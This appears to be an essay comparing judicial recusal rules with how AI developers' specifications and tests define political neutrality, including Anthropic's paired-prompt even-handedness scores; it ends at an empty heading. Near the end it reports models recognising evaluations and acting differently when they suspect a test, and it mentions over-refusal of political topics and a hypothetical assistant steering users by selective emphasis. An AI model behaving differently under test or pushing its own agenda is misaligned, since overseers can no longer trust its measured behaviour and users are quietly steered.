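A stricter rule applies to judges who have a stake in a case, since nobody may judge his own cause. On 25 November 1998 the House of Lords ruled 3–2 that Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, had no immunity from extradition to Spain. Lord Hoffmann's vote was decisive, as Statewatch's *UK* points out. Amnesty International had taken part in the case to argue for extradition, and Hoffmann was a director of a charity that Amnesty wholly controlled.

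Nobody alleged that Hoffmann was actually biased, but the House of Lords (1999) set the order aside without first asking whether he had voted correctly. It extended automatic disqualification, which had mostly concerned financial interests, to judges involved in promoting a cause together with a party to the case. Seven new judges then reheard the appeal in the House of Lords' *Regina v. Bartle and the Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. They ruled 6–1 that the extradition could proceed, but essentially only for torture committed after late 1988, which removed most of the charges.

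The American and British tests differ in wording and in how readily they disqualify a judge, but both concern the judge's connections, conduct and apparent impartiality. Courts applying them don't ask whether the ruling helped the parties equally. In the terms used for AI models, recusal law aims at policy neutrality and perceived neutrality, as judged by an idealised observer rather than the public.

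### The duty to sit and the rule of necessity

Effects matter more in the rules that limit recusal. Under the rule of necessity, a judge with a conflict may hear a case if every other judge who could hear it has the same conflict. The standard example is *United States v. Will* (1980), in which federal judges sued over laws that cancelled increases in their pay. Every federal judge stood to gain, including the nine justices of the Supreme Court. The justices decided the case because their recusal would have left nobody to hear it. They ruled for the judges on two of the four years in dispute.

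The Supreme Court's *Code of Conduct for Justices* (2023), its first formal ethics code, also includes a duty to sit. A justice "is presumed impartial and has an obligation to sit unless disqualified". The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Adopts a Code of Conduct* identifies this duty as a key difference from the code for lower-court judges. In a statement that April, the Supreme Court (2023) had already said that justices may not withdraw for convenience or simply to avoid controversy.

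The commentary on the code justifies this caution by the effects of recusal. Lower courts can substitute one judge for another, but nobody replaces a recused justice on the Supreme Court. When one justice recuses, a party that wants the Court to hear its case must find four votes among eight justices instead of nine. If the Court hears the case, the party still needs five votes to overturn the judgment below. Justice Scalia wrote in 2004 that a missing vote is as bad for that party as a vote for the other side. He was explaining why he would not recuse himself from a case involving Vice-President Dick Cheney, with whom he had gone duck hunting.

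Concern about effects also leads the Supreme Court to read some grounds for recusal narrowly. A justice with school-age nieces and nephews may hear a case about student loans, even though the ruling could affect what they pay. Outside groups can't disqualify a justice by filing a supporting brief. Without this rule, an organisation could remove a justice it expected to vote against it by hiring that justice's sister as its lawyer. Some cases attract more than 100 such briefs, so there would be many chances to do this.

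Critics think the Court gives these effects too much weight. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's Code of Conduct* calls the duty to sit a contested assertion and says almost 40% of the commentary defends the recusal provisions. When Congress revised section 455 in 1974, it meant to end an older duty to sit that had encouraged judges to stay on a case when they doubted whether to withdraw. In Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Digs in on Recusal Practices Criticized as Opaque*, Jennifer Ahearn of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says the provisions weigh heavily against recusal even when a justice has an actual conflict. Each justice also decides alone whether to withdraw, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that nobody should judge his own cause. Under Texas rules, by contrast, an appellate judge who rejects a request to withdraw must refer it to the full court.

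The Court has since improved how it finds conflicts. In January 2026 Justice Samuel Alito withdrew from a case about damage to the Louisiana coast less than a week before the argument, because he owned stock in a company still involved in the litigation in the lower court. The next month the Court announced software that compares the parties and lawyers in each case with a list from each justice's chambers (Howe, *Supreme Court updates recusals process*). Under rule changes in force since 16 March (Supreme Court, 2026), litigants must name all the parties and give their stock ticker symbols. These changes should catch conflicts earlier, but the Court still has no way to replace a justice who withdraws.

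### Empty seats and substitutes

Suppose a friendship makes a trial judge 70% likely to rule for the plaintiff, while a typical judge in the same court would be 50% likely to do so. If the judge withdraws and the court assigns another at random, the plaintiff's chance falls to 50%. If the first judge was also 50% likely to rule for the plaintiff despite the friendship, recusal leaves that chance unchanged, although the new judge may decide differently. The main remaining effect is then delay, which can favour the defendant by postponing payment.

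On the Supreme Court, a likely 5–4 vote to reverse becomes 4–4 if one of the five withdraws. A tie leaves the lower court's judgment in place, so the petitioner, the party asking for reversal, loses. If one of the four withdraws instead, the vote is 5–3 and the petitioner still wins. A single recusal can therefore change the outcome only against the petitioner, provided the other justices' votes stay the same.

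The table quantifies this for an imaginary case in which each of the other eight justices is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the rest. They split 4–4 about 27% of the time, and at least five vote to reverse about 36% of the time.

| How the justice with a conflict would vote | Chance of reversal if the justice sits | If the seat stays empty | If an impartial substitute sits |
|---|---|---|---|
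| Certainly to reverse | 64% | 36% | 50% |
| Equally likely to vote either way | 50% | 36% | 50% |
| Certainly against reversal | 36% | 36% | 50% |

As Scalia said, an empty seat has the same effect as a certain vote against the petitioner. The baseline here is the petitioner's chance of winning with an impartial substitute. A justice determined to reverse raises that chance by 14 percentage points by sitting and lowers it by 14 by recusing. An empty seat doesn't bring the petitioner closer to the baseline in any of the three cases. Real justices' votes are far from independent, which would change the exact figures but not the direction of the effect.

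This supports the Court's claim that recusal has a downside. It does not show that a justice with a serious conflict should stay on the case, because the parties are also entitled to a decision from people without a stake in it. If a justice who owned shares in the petitioner sat, the petitioner's chances of winning might be no further from 50% than if the seat were empty, but the justice would still be a judge in his own cause.

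*Oklahoma Statewide Charter School Board v. Drummond* concerned whether a state could fund a religious charter school. Justice Amy Coney Barrett recused herself without explanation. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Deadlocks in Loss for Religious Charter School* (2025) notes that she was close friends with a key adviser to the school. On 22 May 2025 the other eight justices split evenly, which left the Oklahoma Supreme Court's ruling against the school in place but set no national precedent. According to the American Constitution Society (2025), a majority had seemed open to the school's case at oral argument. Nobody knows how Barrett would have voted, but her vote would have changed the result only if she had sided with the school.

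The Supreme Court needs six justices for a quorum, so it can't act if too many withdraw. In May 2025 five withdrew from *Baker v. Coates*, a plagiarism case against the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates and others. The Court's order, reproduced in Fix the Court's *Multiple Recusals — Finally — in Petition Involving Justices' Book Publisher* (2025), affirmed the lower court's judgment with the same effect as a tie. Baker therefore lost without a Supreme Court ruling on his arguments. Birle's *Supreme Court unable to consider copyright case after four justices recuse* (2026) reports that in October 2026 four justices withdrew from another copyright case, again leaving too few to consider it. Fix the Court's *Positive Steps the Justices Have Taken on Ethics* (2026) welcomes such recusals in cases involving Penguin Random House, which published the justices' books, and says the justices previously did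 not withdraw from these cases. The watchdog is right that the justices' conduct has improved, but each of these recusals also made it harder for a petitioner to win.

Boulder, Colorado's lawsuit over climate damages may be another example. Suncor and ExxonMobil want the Supreme Court to end it, according to Law360's *Oil Cos. Insist High Court Must End Colo. Climate Suit*. On 28 September 2026, a week before the argument, the Court's clerk told the parties that Justice Alito would no longer take part (Harris, 2026). Reason's *Justice Alito Says Recusal in Suncor Energy v. Boulder County* (2026) quotes an interview in which Alito said that his family held shares in some oil and gas companies. The Court's legal office had advised him that he did not have to withdraw, but he thought it prudent to do so.

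That explanation fits poorly with a code that obliges justices to sit unless disqualified. Alito could answer that a reasonable person might have doubted his impartiality even though he owned no shares in the parties, but then the general test would have required him to recuse himself. His caution may also hurt the companies he might have appeared to favour, since a 4–4 vote would let Boulder's lawsuit continue. After the argument, Ford (2026) wrote in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case* that the outcome was uncertain.

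Other top courts avoid this problem by keeping judges in reserve. The UK Supreme Court has twelve justices and usually hears cases in panels of five, so another justice can normally step in. In 2010 Senator Patrick Leahy proposed letting retired American justices fill in for recused ones, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Whoever chose the substitute would have considerable power, especially if the other eight justices seemed likely to tie. Choosing by lottery would be safer, as Benjamin's selection of two replacements in West Virginia shows.

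A judge's recusal comes close to outcome neutrality only when an impartial substitute takes over the case. The same is true when an AI assistant declines to compare two candidates, because a voter who can get the comparison from a good local newspaper is in much the same position as a litigant with a new judge.

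## What AI model specifications require

OpenAI gives its models less room to withdraw from a political question than a judge has to withdraw from a case, which another judge can usually decide. The Model Spec of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) calls refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda", because a refusal implicitly endorses the status quo. Sunstein similarly complained that courts mistook the existing state of affairs for a neutral baseline. But OpenAI also tells the model to default to inaction when two of its highest-ranking rules conflict, so it treats silence as safe when any answer might break such a rule, though not when the topic is merely controversial.

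OpenAI has revised the document since, most recently on 29 October 2026. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026) reports that objectivity remains a strong default. The 2025 wording is therefore still a good guide to the kind of neutrality OpenAI wants.

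### OpenAI's rules on objectivity, agendas and fairness

OpenAI's main rule on neutrality, "Assume an objective point of view", requires different things for different questions. If a user asks whether the Earth is flat, the model should follow the evidence. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. If a user asks whether slavery should be legal, it should say clearly that slavery is wrong. The rule combines both forms of policy neutrality in the euthanasia case, since it requires the model to give no opinion and to treat the rival views evenly.

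OpenAI says the model should present the strongest arguments for each position and give them attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support", so even treatment doesn't mean equal space. These two standards can conflict. Suppose 70% of people hold one view and 30% another, while the evidence is evenly split. In a 600-word answer, dividing the space by acceptance would give the views 420 and 180 words, while dividing it by evidence would give them 300 each. OpenAI doesn't specify which standard should prevail, though it gives priority to scientific support on factual questions. Acceptance seems more relevant to disputes about values, but using it to allocate space, like using polls to allocate airtime, gives the popular view more chances to stay popular. The division also depends on whether the model counts acceptance among its users, in one country or worldwide.

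The model also has to decide which questions are open. OpenAI warns against "false neutrality" where there is no moral ambiguity, but its examples are easy, such as whether tall people may play sports. Mowshowitz similarly considers the answers to many examples in the 2026 version overdetermined and therefore of little help in difficult cases. Abortion is a difficult case because many opponents regard it as a fundamental violation of human rights, and many supporters regard a ban as one. A model that presents both positions without taking a stance treats the question as open, which neither group accepts.

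Another rule forbids the model to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". OpenAI lists several means of steering, including manipulation, concealment of relevant facts, selective emphasis and refusal to engage. Because the rule concerns the purpose behind an answer, it resembles Rawls's neutrality of aim. It also rules out outcome neutrality as a goal for the model. Suppose an assistant noticed that its balanced answers were helping one candidate, and began to stress the other's achievements to keep the race level. It would be using selective emphasis for a purpose that no user or developer had given it.

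OpenAI applies the same reasoning to much larger goals. It aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. If it trained models to obey only instructions it judged good for society, it would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale. Instead, the company considers effects when it writes the rules, and the model follows those rules.

The fairness rule is the closest thing in the Model Spec to the swap test. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to score a student's proof of the Pythagorean theorem from 1 to 5, first under the name Mike and then under the name Maria. Giving Mike 5 and Maria 4.5 for the same proof breaks the rule. The comparison is unusually clean because only an irrelevant name changes, whereas swapping two politicians also swaps their records. The rule covers only the model's own marking, so if Maria's teachers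 had marked her unfairly all year, the model still couldn't raise her score to compensate.

In a passage about intellectual freedom, OpenAI refers to the effects of the model's behaviour. It tells the model not to dodge or suppress a subject if doing the same in many conversations could "shut out some viewpoints from public life". Applying this condition requires imagining the effect of repeated refusals, not measuring public opinion. The condition protects a viewpoint's presence in public life, not its share of support. If a small party fell from 10% to 8% in the polls because voters had read fair accounts of its programme, the model would have done nothing wrong. But it could be in breach if it refused to explain the programme to anyone, even if the party's support held steady.

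OpenAI's limits on political persuasion depend on a message's design and intended audience. The model may write a speech for the general public on why a candidate is the best choice, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. This would hold even if the speech won 5,000 votes and the letter none. OpenAI justifies the limits by the effect its increasingly persuasive models could have, but a message's actual effect doesn't determine whether it breaks them.

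In a more difficult example, a 41-year-old father who plans to vote for X asks the model to change his mind. The model should offer information relevant to his interests and the general arguments for Y, but it should not tailor persuasion to him. OpenAI's reason is that people could otherwise get around the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. The drawback is that a voter who sincerely asks for the argument most likely to change his mind gets a less targeted one.

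### How OpenAI's approach has changed since 2024

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists its default behaviours, which already included an objective point of view and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Even the second default did not require outcome neutrality. It restricted what the model tried to do, so a model could follow it perfectly and still change many minds by accident.

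OpenAI has since narrowed the restriction. Its February 2025 rules, which appear in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, include presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum and treating no topic as off limits. They also prohibit helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that version prioritises user and developer control. By October 2025, the rules required a model to argue with a user who wrote "Taxes are bad. Change my mind". OpenAI was now less concerned with whether the model tries to persuade than with whose purpose the persuasion serves and whom it targets.

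This change was an improvement, because a ban on trying to change minds is hard to reconcile with correcting mistakes and keeps the model from helping users who want to test their own beliefs. Some of the old restraint remains. If a user insists that the Earth is flat and shows no interest in the evidence, the model should state the scientific consensus and not argue further.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026 that mostly concerned mental health, teenagers and models' capabilities. None of the three notices announced a new approach to political balance, but the August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This affects political questions such as "why did A rig the vote?", where describing both sides' explanations would imply that A had rigged it.

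The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec is broader. Because models now take more consequential actions, OpenAI wants them to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the new values, harm minimisation, includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Another, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

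Both values concern effects, but neither requires equal effects on rival sides. A candidate who loses votes because an assistant accurately described her record has hardly suffered the kind of harm OpenAI has in mind. An assistant could also help every voter understand the candidates better while one candidate gained far more support. OpenAI also warns against steering in the new text, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, where it says that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". A model that privately decided the election should stay close would be doing something similar.

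Under a long-standing rule on side effects in OpenAI's Model Spec, models should prefer reversible actions that cause no unpleasant surprises. OpenAI's examples in 2025 were mostly practical, such as spending money, sending emails and deleting files, and did not include changes in a user's political opinions. In 2026 OpenAI moved the rule from the highest level of authority to one that users can override, a change Mowshowitz regretted.

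### Balance, reticence and influence in Anthropic's constitution

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. On politics, though, the two companies ask for much the same conduct. Askell and colleagues want Claude to lean towards giving balanced information on political questions, to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and generally not to volunteer political opinions. If a user asks, Claude should give the best case for most viewpoints. "Most" implies some exceptions, so Anthropic, like OpenAI, has to decide when not to treat viewpoints evenly.

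Anthropic compares Claude's restraint to that of professionals who deal with the public. A doctor may have strong political opinions and keep them from her patients. In one of OpenAI's sample answers on affirmative action, the model instead says it has no opinions on the subject. Both are forms of abstention, but if training has given a model political leanings, claiming to have no opinions could mislead users, while politely declining to share them would not.

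The constitution puts more emphasis on effects than OpenAI's political rules do. Askell and colleagues worry that, because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could influence society far more than one person doing the same. They want Claude to help people reason well and to avoid making people's views more alike.

Homogeneous views and unequal effects are separate problems. Suppose half of an assistant's users are at 20 on an opinion scale from 0 to 100, and half are at 80. If the assistant moves everyone 20 points towards the centre, the groups end up at 40 and 60. The average is still 50, so the outcome is neutral by that measure, but the gap between the groups has fallen from 60 points to 20. Anthropic's concern about homogenisation would apply here, even though a concern for equal effects would not.

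Imagining 1,000 users who send the same message also leads Claude to consider the effects of its answers. Claude is supposed to consider the whole range of people who might plausibly send the message and choose the best response to all of them. If the potential harm is great enough, it should refuse even if only one sender in 1,000 would misuse the answer. If the potential harm is small and the benefit to everyone else is large, it can help even if many senders have bad motives. For a political request, Claude might imagine students, campaign workers and curious voters who all want the case for a tax cut. It would then look for the policy that serves these users best, rather than the one that leaves the parties in equal positions.

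The constitution's absolute prohibitions, which Anthropic calls hard constraints, limit what Claude itself may do and are not goals for it to promote. For example, Claude must never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power over society, but the constraint does not make it responsible for stopping every such attempt by whatever means work. If it did, Claude would have to predict the results of political struggles and intervene in them. Because the constraint covers only its own actions, Claude can refuse to help any faction stage a coup without having to oppose every faction that might attempt one.

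Askell and colleagues admit that the constitution is not fully neutral. It cannot be, because it values honesty, care for others and human oversight of AI, each of which some ethical outlooks reject. Anthropic can still consistently ask Claude to be even-handed, because this is what Patten calls downstream neutrality, which rests on values that are not themselves neutral.

In 2025, Anthropic published some of the character traits it uses in training, in the same article as its test of political bias. One trait has Claude avoid rhetoric that could "unduly alter" people's political views. "Alter" refers to an effect, but "unduly" could refer either to how much views change or to how the rhetoric changes them. A calm and accurate answer that changed many votes might violate the trait on the first reading. On the second, that answer would be acceptable but a deceptive one would not. The second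 reading fits better with the constitution's instruction that Claude state facts accurately on politically sensitive topics. On either reading, rhetoric that unduly moved equal numbers of people towards A and B would violate the trait, so the trait does not require outcome neutrality.

### Which clauses concern conduct, effects or perception

| Developer | Clause | What it targets |
|---|---|---|
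| OpenAI | Take an objective point of view | Conduct (abstention from opinions, even treatment of views) |
| OpenAI | Pursue no agenda | Conduct (the aim behind an answer) |
| OpenAI | Grade Mike and Maria alike | Conduct (even treatment) |
| OpenAI | Don't avoid topics in ways that could shut out viewpoints | Conduct, judged by a possible effect |
| OpenAI | Don't help target voters for manipulation | Conduct (the design of a message) |
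| Anthropic | Give balanced information and the best case for most viewpoints | Conduct (even treatment) |
| Anthropic | Don't volunteer political opinions | Conduct (abstention) |
| Anthropic | Be "rightly seen" as fair across the political spectrum | Perception, provided that conduct earns it |
| Anthropic | Avoid making people's views homogeneous | Effect on the range of views |
| Anthropic | Avoid rhetoric that could "unduly alter" political views | Effect on individuals, probably judged by method |

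Most of these clauses govern the model's behaviour, and the developers mention effects mainly to explain why. But Claude is also supposed to consider its influence on society when it decides how to answer, and OpenAI's models are now supposed to foresee consequences. None of the clauses requires a model to help or hinder rival sides equally. The effects that concern the developers are exclusion, manipulation, homogeneity and harm.

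Suppose researchers found that a model's balanced profiles had shifted an election by giving B 60,000 more votes than A. That alone would not put the developer in breach of its own specification. The developer would be in breach if the model wrote persuasive speeches for B and refused to write them for A, even if the speeches changed no votes. Developers' own checks also examine the model's conduct. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), for example, describes a set of tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec.

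Perception matters less in OpenAI's rules. If a user insists that the model pick a side, it should remind them that its answer doesn't necessarily reflect its developer's view. In OpenAI's example, the user will accept only a choice, so the model flips an imaginary coin and announces the result. Because the model mentions the coin, the user can tell that the answer is arbitrary, which removes most of the problem with a silent coin toss.

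### Neutrality as a default

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, from root rules that nobody can override down to guidelines that the context of a conversation can override. Equal treatment of people is a root rule. Objectivity, which includes balance between opinions, is a user-level default, so users, and businesses that build products on the model, can explicitly switch it off.

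In OpenAI's example, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model should say no and argue against it. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. Its usage policies prohibit some forms of deliberate deception, but a user could still mistake a one-sided product for a neutral one. Anthropic likewise lets developers, which it calls operators, change Claude's political defaults within limits.

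The rule that no topic is off limits is weaker still, because it is a guideline that a product's evident purpose can override. An OpenAI model in a recipe app may decline to discuss sports news, and it could presumably decline to discuss an election for the same reason. This is easier to defend than a general refusal to discuss politics, because the app declines every topic except cooking and its users can easily ask elsewhere.

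OpenAI protects balance more strongly in ChatGPT, its own product. There, the model must not let third parties' customisation introduce biases or omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages in its own products to intentionally compromise objectivity. This promise covers instructions the model receives when it runs, so it does not guarantee that training has left the model balanced.

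OpenAI says a change of viewpoint should also be explicit so that the user can see it. 林 reports that under the 2026 version, users and developers can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not guess which one a user would like. A user whose earlier conversations suggest he is conservative should therefore still get a balanced answer about a tax plan. This rules out mirroring the user's views, which Fisher and colleagues call reflective neutrality.

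That rule may be hard to apply alongside new guidance on context. Newsroom America reports that conversations and memories should help the model understand what people intend and prefer. If the conservative user owns a shop, the model can reasonably explain how the plan would affect shops. But if it leaves out the plan's benefits for employees because it expects him not to care, tailoring the answer to him has slanted it. He would probably not notice, since he cannot see what the model tells other people.

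A model can also treat users evenly when it gives one-sided help on request, if it gives supporters of every side the same quality of help. Suppose 8,000 users ask for an essay in favour of A's housing policy and 2,000 ask for one in favour of B's. A model that serves them all equally well writes four times as many essays for A. Its policy is neutral, and most of the imbalance in its output comes from what users request. To produce equal numbers, it would have to refuse 6,000 of the requests for A or write 6,000 unrequested essays for B.

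### What Google, Meta and xAI publish

Google's published approach to its Gemini app resembles OpenAI's default. On political and other contested subjects, Gemini should offer several points of view unless the user asks for a particular one. In 2024, Google also restricted Gemini from answering many questions about elections, including factual ones. A blanket restriction treats candidates alike, but under the Model Spec it would count as avoiding a topic because it is sensitive.

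When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said that leading language models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and that it wanted Llama to understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue. It also treated unequal refusals as a sign of bias. These are standards for the models' conduct. They are much weaker as defaults than they would be if Meta kept control of the models, because Meta let others download and modify them, and anyone with enough skill could train the balance out of their own copy.

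xAI, which makes the Grok assistant, has published system prompts since May 2025. These are more concrete than a statement of principles, because they are the actual instructions that the model receives. In July 2025 one of them told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed this line within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages. Substantiation is a reasonable standard for claims of every kind, but the instruction singled out one kind for encouragement. An even-handed version would have applied equally to well-supported claims that offend people on the right.

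Google, Meta and xAI all describe how a model should behave, and none promises equal effects. They also disagree about what behaviour is neutral. Google restricts answers to election questions, treating silence as neutral, while Meta's statement emphasises answering both sides and xAI's prompt emphasises a willingness to offend. A model could meet any one of these standards and fail the others.

### The US order on "woke AI"

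On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be truthful, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

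The order gives examples of the behaviour it is meant to stop. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. Another told a user that misgendering someone would be wrong even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's Model Spec contains almost the same hypothetical, and its approved answer is that misgendering one person to stop a nuclear war would be acceptable.

Both principles concern conduct, so a vendor doesn't have to show that its model leaves users' political opinions unchanged or helps the parties equally. The neutrality principle also forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements in a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. A partisan setting could therefore be acceptable if it is disclosed. Disclosure helps users judge an answer, but it does not make the answer balanced.

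The order's wording fails a simple version of the swap test, because its examples of dogma are all ideas associated with the left. Its defenders can reply that the examples reflect failures that had occurred, and that "such as" leaves room for others. The general rule could apply evenly to both sides, but that depends on how officials enforce it, and a vendor that wants government contracts has reason to worry most about the dogma the order names.

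In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance telling agencies to write the two principles into their contracts for language models and to update their procurement policies by March 2026. Vendors must supply documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a description of the model, and must give users a way to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies may ask for more detail, including how the vendor tested for bias. An agency can learn from these documents what a developer intended and how it checked the model, but it learns little about whether the model treats the sides alike unless it also tests the model itself.

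In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, proposed a standard contract clause that included the neutrality requirement. The draft would also have barred AI systems from refusing to produce an analysis because of a vendor's discretionary policies. This goes further than the Model Spec's rule against avoiding topics, because it would cover refusals unrelated to politics. A vendor whose model declined every request to rank politicians by honesty would have treated the parties alike but could still have breached the clause.

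## Tests of conduct: paired prompts and airtime counts

To find out whether a model treats two sides alike, a tester has to send it requests from both and compare the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic published automated versions of this test five weeks apart in late 2025. Regulators and academics have checked broadcasters for much longer, mostly by tallying who speaks and for how long. All of these methods measure conduct, and each depends on which features, g, the tester chooses to compare.

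### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's test closely follows the swap test. It has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 contested topics, mostly from current American politics. The two prompts in a pair are requests for the same kind of help with opposing positions, such as a persuasive essay for the Democratic position on healthcare and another for the Republican one. The nine types of task include essays, funny stories, evaluations of evidence and direct questions about what the model would support.

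The model answers each prompt without seeing the other. A second model, the grader, then reads both answers and judges three things:

- **Even-handedness:** whether both users got a helpful answer, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether an answer acknowledges the other side, through caveats or counterarguments.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declined to help.

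The grader gives a probability for each judgement. According to *political-neutrality-eval*, the documentation for the test's public code, Anthropic splits these probabilities into yes and no at 0.5 and reports percentages. These percentages don't show how confident the grader was. A model whose pairs all got 0.55 for even-handedness would score 100%, while one that got 0.99 on 95% of its pairs and 0.45 on the rest would score 95%.

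Only the even-handedness score compares the two sides. The other two scores are overall rates, so a model that added counterarguments to every conservative essay and to no liberal one would get the same 50% for opposing perspectives as a model that added them to half the essays on each side. A high rate of opposing perspectives is also not clearly good, because someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want objections in it. Policy neutrality requires only that the model treat both sides' essays the same way.

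Anthropic's test measures even treatment and is stricter about refusals than the swap test. A model that refused to write both healthcare essays would pass the swap test, but it should fail Anthropic's because the grader looks for helpful answers to both prompts.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 Anthropic compared six models on even-handedness. Four scored between 94% and 97%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Llama 4 also had the highest refusal rate, at 9%, compared with 5% for Claude Opus 4.1, 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to zero for Grok 4. Anthropic ran the Claude models, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one, which may have affected their scores.

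Later results have superseded these scores. Anthropic reported the next ones in April, in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, followed in September. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports the figures Anthropic gave in October, before the midterm elections.

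| Published | Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | 96% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 89% |
| November 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |
| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, no system prompt | 94.9% |
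| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1, no system prompt | 98.3% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 99% |

The difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 is about 46 pairs out of 1,350. Anthropic attributes it to requests for funny stories with a political point and requests to convince the user. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1% at the same time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes it as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5.

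At 99% only about 14 pairs in 1,350 fail, so the test can no longer distinguish the best models from one another. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, tried a small independent check. It wrote 36 mirror-image pairs and had a judge from outside Anthropic grade the answers. The judge found Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. This is reassuring but imprecise. If the pairs were a random sample, a result of 34 out of 36 would be compatible with a true rate from about 82% to 98%. In repeated runs, the site found stronger evidence of asymmetric answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than from Claude, though it retested only one Claude pair.

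In April Anthropic also said it was working with three outside organisations, including The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, on a broader review of how its models handle free expression and political conversation.

### What the percentage hides

The even-handedness score doesn't show which side a model favours. If a model scores 95%, about 68 pairs failed. The model could have favoured the left in all of them, or each side in 34, and the score would be the same. A voter would care more about this difference than about the difference between 95% and 97%. Fisher and colleagues suggest a more informative "Political Nutrition Label", which would show a model's leanings by dimension, such as economic and social questions, with separate labels for different countries and languages.

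Every topic also counts equally in the score. A model that passes 99% of pairs on 149 topics and fails every pair on immigration still scores 98%. But if a tenth of users' political questions are about immigration, the model treats the sides alike on only 89% of the political questions users ask. Anthropic acknowledges that a better test might weight topics by their importance in public opinion, and that its own test focuses on American politics and doesn't measure performance elsewhere.

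The questions people actually ask are different again. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations in the Claude app on Election Day concerned elections or voting, ten times the share in the earlier sample. Most users wanted information, but those asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to want help weighing the options or deciding. Prompts about familiar national controversies are weak evidence of how a model handles two little-known candidates for a county court, where it may find far more material on one than on the other.

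Each test consists of one short prompt and one answer, whereas people argue, follow up and change the subject. Anthropic's tests of election misuse suggest that this difference matters, because Mythos 5.1 responded appropriately to 99.67% of harmful single requests but to only 90% of longer adversarial conversations. Those tests measured misuse rather than bias, and the longer ones were designed to be difficult, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary political conversations. But a model that gives balanced first answers to both prompts in a pair could still drift towards the user's side as a conversation continues.

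Models may also recognise a test. Anthropic has published the prompts, and Mythos 5.1's training data extend to June 2026, so it could have encountered them in training unless the company filtered them out. Even unseen prompts may look like a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's general behaviour audit of the later Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, a judge found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes what the model does. A model that suspected political prompts were a test would presumably answer more even-handedly than usual, which would make the published score too high.

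As Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* notes, models that focus on facts can appear biased when the facts favour one side, and a grader that looks for similarly strong evidence on both sides may mark them down. The test includes enough value questions that this probably has little effect on the overall score, but a developer who trained hard for the last 1% might teach the model to invent a better case for the weaker side.

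### Disagreements between graders

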